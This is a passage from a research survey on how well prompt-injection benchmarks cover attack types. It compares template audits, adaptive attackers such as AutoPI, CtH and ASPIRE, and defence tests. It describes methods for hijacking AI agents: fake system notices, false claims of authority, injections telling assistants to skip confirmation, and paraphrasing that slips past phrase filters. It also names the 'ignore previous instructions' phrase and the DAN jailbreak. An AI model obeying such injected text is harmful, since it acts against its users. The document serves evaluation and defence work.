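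The sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for the 17.5% runs from about 9% to 32%. Chang and colleagues also chose the model partly because it did so well on the original tests, so the contrast might be smaller for another model. Still, the new tests use the same application and channel as the old ones. An attack that changes the recipient of an email the user asked for would stay in the cell for system hijacking by indirect injection, which Iyer and colleagues rate as fully covered.

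## Audits made by labelling the attack texts

A benchmark's documentation often doesn't show how its attacks are worded. InjecAgent, for example, sorts its attacks by goal. SEP, which tests whether models can separate instructions from data, labels its attacks by their position in the text. To learn how the attacks persuade or trick a model, an auditor has to read them. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the attack texts of thirteen benchmarks with the six classes of PIAtlas, without running any attacks. They found that four benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences for agents contain only two to four of the classes.

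### From attack texts to templates

Damianakis and Psounis surveyed public prompt-injection datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026. They kept twenty that anyone could download under the MIT licence and that had at least "attack" or "harmless" labels. The licence let them republish the texts as one collection, PICorpus, but requiring it excluded benchmarks with other licences. They also excluded benchmarks containing only jailbreaks, such as HarmBench, because those have no application or user instructions to override.

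The datasets had 868,374 records, of which 48.8% were exact duplicates. The TaskTracker dataset had 321,888 rows but only 4,190 different texts. PICorpus has 444,498 distinct attack instructions, but about 94% come from public competitions, and some of those entries aren't attacks. Dataset size is therefore a poor guide to how much the benchmarks test.

For the audit, Damianakis and Psounis counted templates. A template is an attack text with a placeholder for its payload, the words that state what the attacker wants. If a benchmark puts the same fake system notice around twenty malicious requests, it has twenty attacks but one template. Counting templates therefore prevents a long list of goals from being mistaken for a variety of attack constructions.

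The suites had 4,663 distinct templates, excluding the competition entries. A language model labelled each template with every class it found, and its labels closely matched the first author's. The audit omits texts with no separable template. For CyberSecEval, a cybersecurity suite, it covers 154 templates and omits 1,061 other texts. If a class is empty in the results, no template has it, but an omitted text might.

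### Coverage by benchmark

Damianakis and Psounis count a benchmark as covering a class if at least 5% of its templates belong to that class. In the table below, the first five benchmarks test agents, and BrowseSafe contains attacks on agents that browse the web. The others are more general collections, including the examples from Greshake and colleagues' early paper on indirect injection. The six class columns give the percentage of templates in each class, and a template can belong to several.

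| Benchmark | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB (Agent Security Bench) | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
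| Agent-SafetyBench | 24 | 96 | 29 | 13 | 33 | 67 | 71 | 6 |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 99 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 | 5 |
| PIArena | 495 | 97 | 42 | 15 | 40 | 4 | 57 | 5 |
| TaskTracker | 730 | 100 | 23 | 12 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SEP | 544 | 100 | 16 | 12 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 6 |
| Greshake and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 85 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 6 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 19 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
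| PromptInject | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| All templates | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 |

ASB, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn all use commands and structural spoofing. AgentDojo and AgentDyn add a little obfuscation and some social engineering, mostly messages that claim to come from the user. None of the four has a template with scenario framing, so a developer who ran all of them would cover only four of the six classes. BrowseSafe and PIArena together cover all six, but a developer might have to adapt the attack texts to the agent's own channels. Running SEP after TaskTracker would add almost nothing, since the two share 542 templates.

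Damianakis and Psounis conclude that a model-level defence's score on one agent benchmark is evidence about two to four ways of subverting a model, not about prompt injection in general. This narrow coverage matters less for a defence that controls where an agent can send data regardless of what the model has read, because its protection doesn't depend on the injection's wording.

The table describes all the templates in a benchmark, but a tester may use only some of them. AgentDojo's "important message" attack has three classes because it combines a command, a tag that presents the text as a notice to the model, and a claim to be the user. Its "ignore previous instructions" attack has only one. A tester who runs AgentDojo with just one of these attacks therefore tests either three classes or one, while the table lists four for the benchmark.

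### Why Agent-SafetyBench's count misleads

Of the 24 templates in Agent-SafetyBench, 20 are jailbreaks aimed at the model's safety training, including well-known persona prompts such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"). The other four are injections that contain only instruction manipulation. The benchmark therefore covers all six classes, more than AgentDojo, if jailbreaks are counted, but only one class if they are not. Damianakis and Psounis say that analyses can leave it out.

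Only CyberSecEval and the collection by Greshake and colleagues include injections from all six classes, and both are small. The Greshake collection has six templates each for obfuscation, social engineering and scenario framing.

The count of six classes for all 4,663 templates also depends on a few benchmarks. BrowseSafe supplies nearly nine tenths of the templates with scenario framing, and PIArena supplies about 72% of those with output coercion. Obfuscation passes the 5% threshold at 5.4%, but when Damianakis and Psounis corrected the shares using the first author's hand labels, its estimated share fell to 4.6%, which would reduce the count to five.

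### How the 5% rule affects small benchmarks

AgentDojo's percentages come from 36 templates. All 36 are labelled with instruction manipulation, 34 with structural spoofing, 32 with social engineering and three with obfuscation. A class needs 5% of the templates to count, which here means at least two. If a second labeller removed the obfuscation label from two of the three templates, AgentDojo's coverage would drop from four classes to three.

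Such a disagreement is plausible because the obfuscation templates pass tool arguments as data, and a labeller has to decide which of two PIAtlas rules applies. An instruction written as data or code is obfuscation, but a data field that presents its contents as trusted is structural spoofing.

The number of templates a class needs also varies greatly with the size of the benchmark. The last column below shows the results if the rule instead set a fixed minimum of five templates per class.

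| Benchmark | Templates needed to reach 5% | Classes covered at 5% | Classes with at least five templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentDojo | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| InjecAgent | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| PIArena | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| BrowseSafe | 54 | 5 | 6 |
| ASB | 100 | 2 | 2 |

Under the 5% rule, about 20 templates are too few for PIArena to count as covering scenario framing, while a single template is enough for AgentDyn to count as covering obfuscation. In BrowseSafe, obfuscation and output coercion both round to 5%, but only one reaches the threshold. Changing at most five of its 1,079 labels would give BrowseSafe all six classes.

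A minimum number of templates per class is a better rule for a coverage statement than a minimum percentage, because a percentage measures a class's share of the benchmark, not whether the benchmark tests it seriously. Under a percentage rule, adding 1,000 different plain commands to AgentDojo would reduce its coverage from four classes to one, even though all the old attacks would still be there.

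Near-duplicates can inflate a template count, though. ASB's 2,000 templates consist of five wrappers, each repeated with 400 tool names. Two of the wrappers contain structural spoofing, so the benchmark has 800 templates in that class but only two distinct wordings. An auditor should count wordings that differ in more than the tool name.

### How attacks combine classes

Of the 4,663 templates, 38.3% have one class, 77% have one or two, and none has all six. Since instruction manipulation appears in 99.2% of the templates, an attack with two classes is nearly always a command plus one other device, such as a fake tag or a claim of authority. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks usually combine several techniques from only a few classes.

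ASB has a large effect on these figures because it supplies 43% of the templates. Its attacks never have more than two classes, and 60% of them are commands with nothing added. Without ASB, only about 22% of the templates have a single class, and about 59% have one or two, compared with 77% when ASB is included. The 77% therefore partly reflects how one benchmark generated its attacks.

Some combinations are common and others are rare.

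| Combination | Templates |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation and structural spoofing | 1,633 |
| Instruction manipulation and social engineering | 1,360 |
| Instruction manipulation and scenario framing | 626 |
| Social engineering and scenario framing | 482 |
| Structural spoofing and social engineering | 428 |
| Scenario framing and output coercion | 75 |

These groups overlap because a template with three classes appears in three pairs. About three quarters of the templates with scenario framing also use social engineering, so a model's resistance to them is weak evidence that it resists scenario framing alone. The builder can fix this by adding templates that contain only scenario framing and a command.

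### Publishing the class row

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish its row of class percentages, and that anyone who evaluates a model or defence publish the row for the attacks they used. Readers could then see which classes are missing without collecting and labelling the texts themselves. The row needs no test results, unlike the technique coverage that Damianakis and Psounis report for AutoPI.

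They also advise builders to include several distinct templates for every class, with extra ones for obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion, and to add attacks from people who adapt to a defence. They don't specify how many templates count as "several". A builder should therefore publish the number of distinct templates beside each percentage, and report jailbreaks and injections in separate rows.

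A builder can publish the row even if the prompts are secret, but if a tool generates new attacks for each target, someone has to label the generated texts first.

### Comparison with the document audit

In the document audit, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two of 24 cells. In the text audit, InjecAgent covers two of six classes and AgentDojo covers four. The results are compatible because the schemes classify different things.

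Iyer and colleagues mapped both benchmarks by delivery and goal, so a plain command and a message posing as the user go in the same cell if their delivery and goal match. PIAtlas classes don't depend on delivery or goal. Those two messages therefore go in different classes, while a plain command to steal data and one to transfer money go in the same class.

Three possible additions to the email suite show what each audit would miss.

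| New test | Change in the document audit | Change in the text audit |
|---|---|---|
| An email uses scenario framing to make the assistant forward mail | None | Adds scenario framing |
| An email uses a plain command to make the assistant stop working | Adds service disruption by indirect injection | None |
| A calendar invitation uses a plain command to make the assistant forward mail | None | None |

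The calendar invitation tests a new way into the application, but it would not change the result of either audit. Iyer and colleagues' scheme has a leaf for injections in meeting invitations, but their audit counts only whole cells. Damianakis and Psounis keep some information about delivery with each record but leave it out of the class row.

The document audit is quicker and works for suites whose builders withhold the attacks, as MLCommons does. It can also include jailbreak methods such as PAIR, which write new text for each target. The text audit takes more work but can expose repetition, such as ASB's five wrappers. An auditor with access to the texts should do both, because each shows gaps that the other can't.

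The percentages from the two audits aren't comparable. InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover 2 of 24 cells (8%) in one audit and 4 of 6 classes (67%) in the other. The second figure is higher because PIAtlas divides attacks into fewer, broader groups along a different axis.

### The class row of the email suite

The email suite's declaration listed no social engineering in its ten injected emails. Suppose an auditor reads the texts and finds that eight contain only a plain command to forward mail, while the other two also claim to come from the owner's manager. That claim is social engineering, so the declaration was wrong.

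| Class | Emails | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 10 | 100% |
| Social engineering | 2 | 20% |
| Structural spoofing | 0 | 0% |
| Obfuscation | 0 | 0% |
| Scenario framing | 0 | 0% |
| Output coercion | 0 | 0% |

The emails cover two of the six classes. With only ten emails, a single claim of authority would have been enough to pass the 5% threshold. Counting templates instead of emails would also change the shares. If the eight plain emails contain only the request, they all reduce to the same template once the request is replaced with a placeholder. The suite then has at most three email templates, and the share with social engineering rises from 20% to as much as 67% without any new tests.

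Adding the ninety chat jailbreaks to the same row would cause the same problem as in Agent-SafetyBench. Of the 100 tests, 60% would use scenario framing and 30% obfuscation, while social engineering would fall to 2% and no longer count. The suite would appear to cover three classes, but no email uses two of them. A customer worried about hostile email needs a row that covers only the emails.

Four classes are missing from that row, and the text audit casts doubt on the reasons the builder gave for three of them.

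- **Scenario framing:** The builder assumed that role-play needs a chat. But about half of BrowseSafe's templates use scenario framing, and those attacks reach the model through web pages.
- **Structural spoofing:** The builder was waiting to learn the format of the application's messages. Under PIAtlas's rules, a tag that presents text as a notice to the model also counts, even if it doesn't imitate a particular system. The builder can therefore write some of these tests now.
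- **Obfuscation:** The builder expected the mail filter to block encoded text. Instructions in another language or in unusual wording are also obfuscation, and a filter that looks for encodings might let them through.

The builder had no time to write tests for the fourth class, output coercion. One possible test is an email that tells the assistant not to ask its owner for confirmation, a technique that also appears in BrowseSafe. This test would be useful for any assistant that relies on asking for confirmation to prevent mistakes.

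The builder had set a minimum of ten email tests per class. If each new email adds only one class to the command, meeting that minimum takes 48 more emails, ten for each of the four missing classes and eight for social engineering.

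## Experiments that compare coverage with attack success

An auditor who finds that no AgentDojo template uses scenario framing still needs an experiment to learn whether it would work against an agent. Damianakis and Psounis, who had found this gap in the benchmark, ran one with AutoPI. They succeeded with scenario framing in 16 AgentDojo scenarios, so the agent they attacked had a weakness that the benchmark's own templates didn't test.

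Experiments also show that an attacker who succeeds with only a few techniques can break more scenarios than one who succeeds with many, so the attack success rate and the number of successful techniques can rank the same attackers differently. Neither figure distinguishes techniques that failed from those nobody tried.

### How AutoPI searches

PIAtlas divides its six classes into 34 techniques, and AutoPI uses a version that divides the techniques into 132 sub-techniques. AutoPI takes the user's task, the attacker's goal and the injection point from an existing benchmark and changes only the injected text.

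AutoPI usually begins with a fixed template. It then tries each sub-technique in turn. For each one, a language model called the generator receives a definition, usually with an example, along with the user's task, the attacker's goal and the document that will contain the injection. The generator writes one short injection, AutoPI runs the agent, and the benchmark's own checker determines whether the attacker's goal was reached.

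If the sweep fails, AutoPI reworks the failed injections. The same language model, acting as a judge, reads the transcript and gives a reason for the failure, such as the agent treating the injection as data. The generator then writes a variant meant to keep the same sub-technique. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to summarise a web article for a colleague, and the attacker wants it to send that colleague a phishing link. AutoPI succeeded on the seventh attempt with a line that imitated an error message.

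The full version makes up to 529 attempts per scenario: the template, 132 injections and three variants of each injection (1 + 132 + 3 × 132). A second version skips the sweep and makes up to 600 attempts at reworking the template. Both stop at the first success in a scenario.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that also served as AutoPI's generator and judge. PIMiner uses a library of strategies built from practice attacks on the same target in AgentDojo. Climbing the Hill (CtH) is a model trained by reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo needs no training but skips the office suite, the hardest of AgentDojo's four.

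| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed template | 1 | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| AutoPI, template and sweep | 133 | 24.4% | 26 | 54 |
| AutoPI, full version | 529 | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, reworked template | 601 | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | 41 | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 99 per injection point, plus 5 replays | 62.2% on three suites | 21 | 38 |

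Some attackers use far more computing per attempt than others, so the budgets in the table limit each one to about as much computing as AutoPI's full version, including any training. But AutoDojo used about three times that limit. The technique counts for PIMiner and CtH come from longer runs of 100 attempts per scenario.

### High success with few techniques

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI but covered ten fewer techniques. The full version of AutoPI succeeded with 91% of the techniques, while none of the other attackers exceeded 65%. More than 99% of CtH's successful injections contained a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model on those successes would have many examples of one kind of attack and none of several others that also work, such as writing the whole instruction in French.

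AutoPI's two versions show the same trade-off. With 529 attempts each, the version that reworks AgentDojo's template broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, and the full version broke 42.9% using 31. The template was written for AgentDojo's scenarios, so small changes to it often succeed, and 99% of those successes kept at least one of its techniques.

That advantage disappeared on IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use. A scenario counts as broken only if the attack meets all its criteria, which often include hiding the harmful action from the user. AgentDojo's template broke none. Reworking it for up to 529 attempts broke 12, while AutoPI's full version broke 14, CtH 15 and PIMiner 16. PIMiner had built its library on 20 of these scenarios. On the other 21, AutoPI's full version broke 10, PIMiner 9 and CtH 8. With so few scenarios, these differences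 are weak evidence about which attacker is best.

In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict when they let the attacker choose the injection's goal and location as well. Their program, also called ASPIRE, first lists the places where an agent reads outside content and the tools through which it could do harm. It then builds a graph of possible routes from those places to those tools, such as from a calendar entry through the agent's planning to a sent email. Two language-model "experts" use the graph to propose tests. The explore expert looks for new kinds of harm, and the exploit expert repairs failed attacks that look promising and checks whether known attacks work elsewhere.

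Each test combines a consequence, an injection method and an environment (the place that holds the injection). ASPIRE also writes an innocent user request that should lead the agent to read the injection. After each test, it updates the graph with where the attack succeeded or stalled. He et al. count every distinct combination with at least one success as a unique vulnerability. An email that makes the agent forward mail and a calendar entry that does the same therefore count as two vulnerabilities, even if their wording is identical.

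| Experts used | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A tester who looked only at success rates would choose the exploit expert over the explore expert, and would find less than a third as many vulnerabilities. The experiment slightly exaggerates this difference, because the exploit-only version was limited to the candidate tests ASPIRE had listed before running any attacks. Still, using both experts gave the best result on both measures, so a tester with enough budget doesn't always have to give up success for variety.

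ASPIRE's success rates aren't comparable with AutoPI's, because ASPIRE reports the share of individual tests that succeed, while AutoPI reports the share of scenarios broken within hundreds of attempts. ASPIRE also chooses its own goals and user requests. He et al. report that three rival attackers almost never succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash, but at least the published ones had to work with the benchmark's fixed user tasks. Some of ASPIRE's lead may come from choosing its own goals and requests rather than from better attack texts.

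This freedom helps find untested forms of delivery. In a simulated Slack workspace, ASPIRE put an injection in the title of a channel that contained no messages, and the agent invited outsiders to the workspace. Like the calendar invitation, a channel title wouldn't show up as a gap in either audit on paper. If the email suite's builder started as ASPIRE does, by listing everything the assistant reads, the list would include calendar invitations and attachments before anyone wrote a test.

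### One technique against a general attack

Even an adaptive attacker with a free choice of techniques can leave a weakness unexploited. As mentioned earlier, Gemini 3.8 Flash had 60% survival against a general attacker and 36% against one that could use only a technique called turn injection, in the same tool-use scenarios. These figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as cited by Damianakis and Psounis.

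The restriction raised the attacker's success from 40% to 64%, but a larger attempt budget could explain part of the difference, because Damianakis and Psounis give a limit of 150 attempts only for the general attacker. Survival against both attackers could be from 0% to 36%, depending on how many scenarios both of them broke.

The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, accuses Google of comparing its new model with whichever older Gemini model makes the new one look better on a given measure. That criticism doesn't affect this result much, since both figures are for the same older model, but it would matter to a reader who used the figures to judge how much Gemini 4 had improved.

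Suite builders can apply this by reserving some attempts for each technique. A declaration that gives only the total, "150 adaptive attempts per scenario", would be accurate even if the search hardly tried turn injection.

AutoPI's sweep reserves attempts in this way, but it isn't exhaustive either. The full version of AutoPI never succeeded with fragmented text, rewording or emotional appeals, though each worked for at least one of the other attackers. AutoPI stops at the first success, so it may not have tried those techniques in the scenarios where they would have worked.

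### Why coverage falls against a strong target

Technique coverage counts only techniques that succeed, so it depends heavily on the target. Damianakis and Psounis ran the same sweep against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model.

| AutoPI's full version on AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-techniques in the sweep | 132 | 132 |
| Most attempts per scenario | 529 | 529 |
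| Scenarios | 946 | 97 |
| Scenarios broken | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| Classes with a success | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Techniques with a success | 31 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Sub-techniques with a success | 78 of 132 | 10 of 132 |

AutoPI's declared coverage is the same in both columns, but its technique coverage falls from 91% to 26%. AutoPI made about 44,500 attempts against Haiku, an average of more than 300 for each sub-technique, so reading the 26% as declared coverage would wrongly suggest that it left out three quarters of the techniques.

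Differences in the experiments account for some of the fall. Damianakis and Psounis used fewer scenarios for Haiku than for Qwen, and they counted a technique for Haiku only if all three of their automated labellers found it, while two were enough for Qwen. But the number of successes seems to matter most. Eight successes drawn at random from AutoPI's Qwen run contain about ten techniques on average, and the six successes against Haiku contain nine. So the Haiku figure mainly reflects how few attacks worked, and is weak evidence of which techniques Haiku resists better than Qwen.

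The comparison between attackers on Haiku also depends on a handful of successes. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals'. AutoPI succeeded in six scenarios, only one more than either CtH or PIMiner, while AutoDojo succeeded in four of the 57 it ran. AgentDojo's fixed template alone also succeeded in four.

If a target resists every attack, a thorough suite and an empty one both have a technique coverage of zero. Suppose the email suite's plain commands succeed twice in ten tries, and the developer then switches to a model that resists all ten. Technique coverage would fall to zero although the suite hadn't changed. The builder's declaration should still list ten tests of plain commands, now with no successes, and no tests of fake system messages.

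ASPIRE (He et al.) offers a better way to report such results, a map that separates confirmed vulnerabilities, partial successes, failures and untested combinations. He et al. don't treat failed attempts as proof of security. A builder could publish the same four categories for every class and channel, with the number of attempts in each.

Those numbers have to describe the attacks that reached the target, which may differ from the ones the tester requested. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 132 successful injections from AutoPI's sweep (the number of sub-techniques is also 132, by coincidence). They found that 97 of these (73%) contained the sub-technique AutoPI had requested, and 85% belonged to the requested class. On IPI Arena, the generator returned no usable text for 24% of the full version's sweep attempts because it declined some of the attacker's goals. A builder who uses generated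 attacks should therefore label a sample of the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, and count an attempt towards a class only if its text belongs there.

### A taxonomy as both guide and yardstick

AutoPI uses PIAtlas to write its injections, and Damianakis and Psounis, who devised PIAtlas, also use it to score them. An attacker that works through a list will naturally do well when it is scored on how many items from that list it covers. Damianakis and Psounis recognised this problem and made several checks.

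The three labellers were separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 that saw only the injected text, so AutoPI gets no credit just for requesting a technique. However, one of the authors judged the disputed labels used to measure the labellers' accuracy. A safety filter also blocked some labelling calls, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of CtH's from the coverage counts on AgentDojo.

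Damianakis and Psounis then compared the attackers at equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's full version covers 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and CtH 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5.

The result can reverse in small samples. With eight successes each on IPI Arena, PIMiner covers 16.9 techniques and AutoPI covers 8.8. PIMiner puts about five techniques into each injection, while AutoPI usually uses one or two. A few long injections can therefore appear to cover many techniques. The same can happen in a paper audit that allows several labels per attack.

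The last check measures variety with two embedding models instead of PIAtlas. An embedding model turns each injection into a list of numbers, and injections with similar texts get similar numbers. Across all the AgentDojo successes, the injections from AutoPI's full version and PIMiner are about equally varied according to one model, while PIMiner's are more varied according to the other. On scenarios that the fixed template couldn't break, AutoPI's injections are the most varied according to both models.

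Together, the checks support the claim that AutoPI searches more widely than CtH and AutoDojo, but its lead over PIMiner is less certain. The checks can't show that PIAtlas divides attacks into the right classes, and Damianakis and Psounis haven't run AutoPI with a different taxonomy.

ASPIRE has a similar problem. It proposes many of the consequences itself, so the number of unique vulnerabilities depends on how finely it distinguishes harms. The number of environments is also unclear. In one comparison, He and colleagues report vulnerabilities in 40 environments, but elsewhere they list only 27 in total, which suggests that they divided them differently. A count of 96 vulnerabilities therefore means little outside their study, although comparisons within it are more informative.

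ASPIRE and AutoPI also leave different gaps. ASPIRE reached every environment on its list of 27 but reports only six injection methods. AutoPI tries 132 sub-techniques but takes its goals and delivery from the benchmark. To fill in the email suite's whole declaration, a tester could use an approach like ASPIRE's to choose goals and channels, and one like AutoPI's to write the injections for each.

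### Measuring what a defence changes

A defence can lower the attack success rate without removing many vulnerabilities, or the reverse. He et al. tested three defences against ASPIRE. MELON, mentioned earlier, reruns the agent, Spotlighting marks outside content so that the model can tell it from instructions, and PI-Guard is a trained injection detector.

| Defence | Tests that succeeded on AgentDojo | Unique vulnerabilities |
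|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 84 |

PI-Guard lowers the attack success rate most. MELON removes the most vulnerabilities but barely changes the success rate on AgentDojo. All six injection methods still worked against every defence. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because ASPIRE writes new tests each time and adapts them to the defence. In AgentDojo's office suite, for instance, the attack success rate rose from 35.4% to 47.7% when the agent used Spotlighting.

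In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to attribute each reduction to a particular defence. He built four small programs that imitate LLM applications. The first has no defences. The second refuses requests that match any of eight known attack phrases or patterns. The third limits the length of answers, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. The fourth has all of these defences, plus a login for the list of tools and a filter that removes credentials and personal data.

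He then sent 17 attack templates for five of OWASP's ten threats. The results are counts of findings, each one sign of vulnerable behaviour. A template can produce several findings because the test software sends it to several addresses.

| OWASP threat | Templates | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01, prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
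| LLM02, disclosure of sensitive information | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM06, excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LLM07, system prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM10, unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, a company that installed only the phrase filter could report no findings for prompt injection and still be exposed to three of the other four threats. A single score for the "OWASP Top 10" would not show that exposure.

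The column for usage limits is misleading, though, because it makes them appear to stop prompt injection, system prompt leakage and the disclosure of secrets, which they weren't designed to do. Maiorano explains that the test software exceeded the limit of five requests per second, so the target rejected later requests whatever they contained. In a separate test with 60 templates, he kept the requests below the limit, and the same target blocked none of them. The limit also wouldn't stop an attacker who sends one message a minute.

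Those zeros therefore come from attacks that never really tested the target, so a declaration should include how fast the tester sent the attacks.

### What paraphrasing reveals

Maiorano next had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each of the 60 templates that kept the intent but avoided the original trigger words. The phrase filter blocked 4 of the 20 original prompt-injection templates (20%) but 5 of their 100 paraphrases (5%). For system prompt leakage, it blocked 2 of 8 originals (25%) and none of 40 paraphrases.

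The paraphrases belong to the same OWASP entries as the originals, so an audit by OWASP entry would show the same coverage for both sets. Only running both sets shows that the filter depends on particular words. The email suite has the same weakness if its eight plain emails all use similar wording, because a mail filter could learn to block that wording and still let through other commands to forward mail.

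The 20% before any paraphrasing is more striking, because the same filter had removed every prompt-injection finding in the first test, which used only six templates. In the larger set, it missed 16 of the 20. "No findings for LLM01" was true of the first test, but it reflected how well the filter's phrases matched those six templates.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The samples are small, and the significance tests treat five paraphrases of one template as unrelated attacks, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept the original intent.

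He also says that usage limits resist paraphrasing, since their block rate doesn't fall, but this experiment isn't evidence for that. The block rate was 0% for both the originals and the paraphrases, so it could not have fallen. It is still reasonable to expect a cap on requests to work regardless of wording.

Maiorano repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of defences and measured identical block rates. He concludes that the model's safety training added no measurable protection beyond the phrase filter. However, the test counted a response as blocked only if it contained the filter's standard refusal phrase or an error code for a forbidden or excessive request. Gemini may have refused some attacks in its own words, and the test would not have counted those refusals as blocked.

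Damianakis and Psounis tested a different kind of defence, which restricts what the agent can do. They took injections that had worked against Qwen and sent each one once to the same model with Progent, DRIFT or ROPE in place. On 351 scenarios, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections succeeded again. AutoPI didn't adapt the injections to the defences, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. The defences also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

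### Turning a benchmark into rules

These experiments all need an attacker, but in *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) study harm that an agent can cause when its user has no bad intentions. For example, an agent might transfer money to an old account number, or choose between two people with the same name without asking. Their method, SafeAudit, estimates how many such cases a safety benchmark misses and doesn't need a classification scheme.

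SafeAudit first turns the benchmark into safety rules. For each test case, a language model writes a specific rule that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour, such as a requirement to confirm the recipient when a search returns several matches. An algorithm then repeatedly selects the rule that protects against the largest number of remaining cases, and a person removes duplicates. The final set is supposed to make the agent safe on every case in the benchmark.

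Another language model generates new cases from the agent's tools. It first lists 25 patterns of tool use that could go wrong when the agent looks something up, acts on it or checks the result. It then writes 20 realistic situations for each pattern, for a total of 500 cases. The users in these cases range from people in a hurry to people who have told the agent not to ask for confirmation.

Chen and colleagues run the new cases and add the benchmark's rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time. Whenever a case becomes safe, they remove it. The result is the uncovered rate:

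uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after all the rules / all generated cases

The uncovered rate is the share of cases still unsafe at the end, so 110 unsafe cases out of 500 would be a rate of 22%. Chen and colleagues tested four environments from each of three benchmarks, including Agent-SafetyBench, and reported that more than 20% of unsafe behaviours remained uncovered. Their main experiments used older, inexpensive models such as GPT-4o-mini.

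SafeAudit's measure has an advantage over counting labels because it doesn't count a case as new if the rule for an earlier case already prevents it, even if the two cases look different. A benchmark builder can also use the remaining cases directly as new tests.

But an uncovered case doesn't always mean that the benchmark lacked a relevant test. The agent may have had the right rule and ignored it, which is quite likely with a small model and a long list of rules. The procedure can also remove a case from the uncovered set by chance. If an agent behaves unsafely in a case 90% of the time whatever the rules, the case has only about a 35% chance of remaining after ten separate runs (0.9^10), because a single safe run removes it.

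The rate also depends on how good the generator is. Chen and colleagues find that it rises as they generate more cases, and they don't claim to measure absolute completeness. The 20% is a share of the situations their generator produced, not of everything that could go wrong for real users.

This method would turn all ten injected emails in the email suite into roughly one rule, that the assistant must not forward mail on the instructions of an incoming email. An email that made the assistant delete messages would probably remain unsafe under that rule, so it would count as uncovered. A fake system message with an instruction to forward mail might also remain unsafe, even though the rule forbids the action, because the model might not treat the instruction as coming from an email. The builder would have to read the cases that remained unsafe to learn whether the suite lacked a goal or a construction.

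The method would also find failures that none of the suite's classes describe. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to forward a contract to Sam, but the address book has two Sams and the assistant picks the wrong one. The contract reaches someone who shouldn't have it, as it would after a successful injection, but nobody attacked the assistant. A suite that tests only jailbreaks and injections can reasonably leave this out, as long as its declaration says it doesn't test ordinary mistakes.

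## What real attackers use, and how classes change

A suite's stated classes can be accurate even if its mix of attacks differs from the one people would use against the target. Two sources give some idea of what attackers use. In a public contest to hijack an email assistant, attackers hid and disguised their instructions far more often than in benchmarks. In published reports of attacks on real products, attackers usually wrote simple text and put much of their skill into getting it to the model or getting data out.

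### The LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that drew 839 participants in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Each attacker wrote an email to a simulated user, who then made an ordinary request to an assistant, such as asking for a summary of recent mail. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address and no defence flagged the attacker's email.

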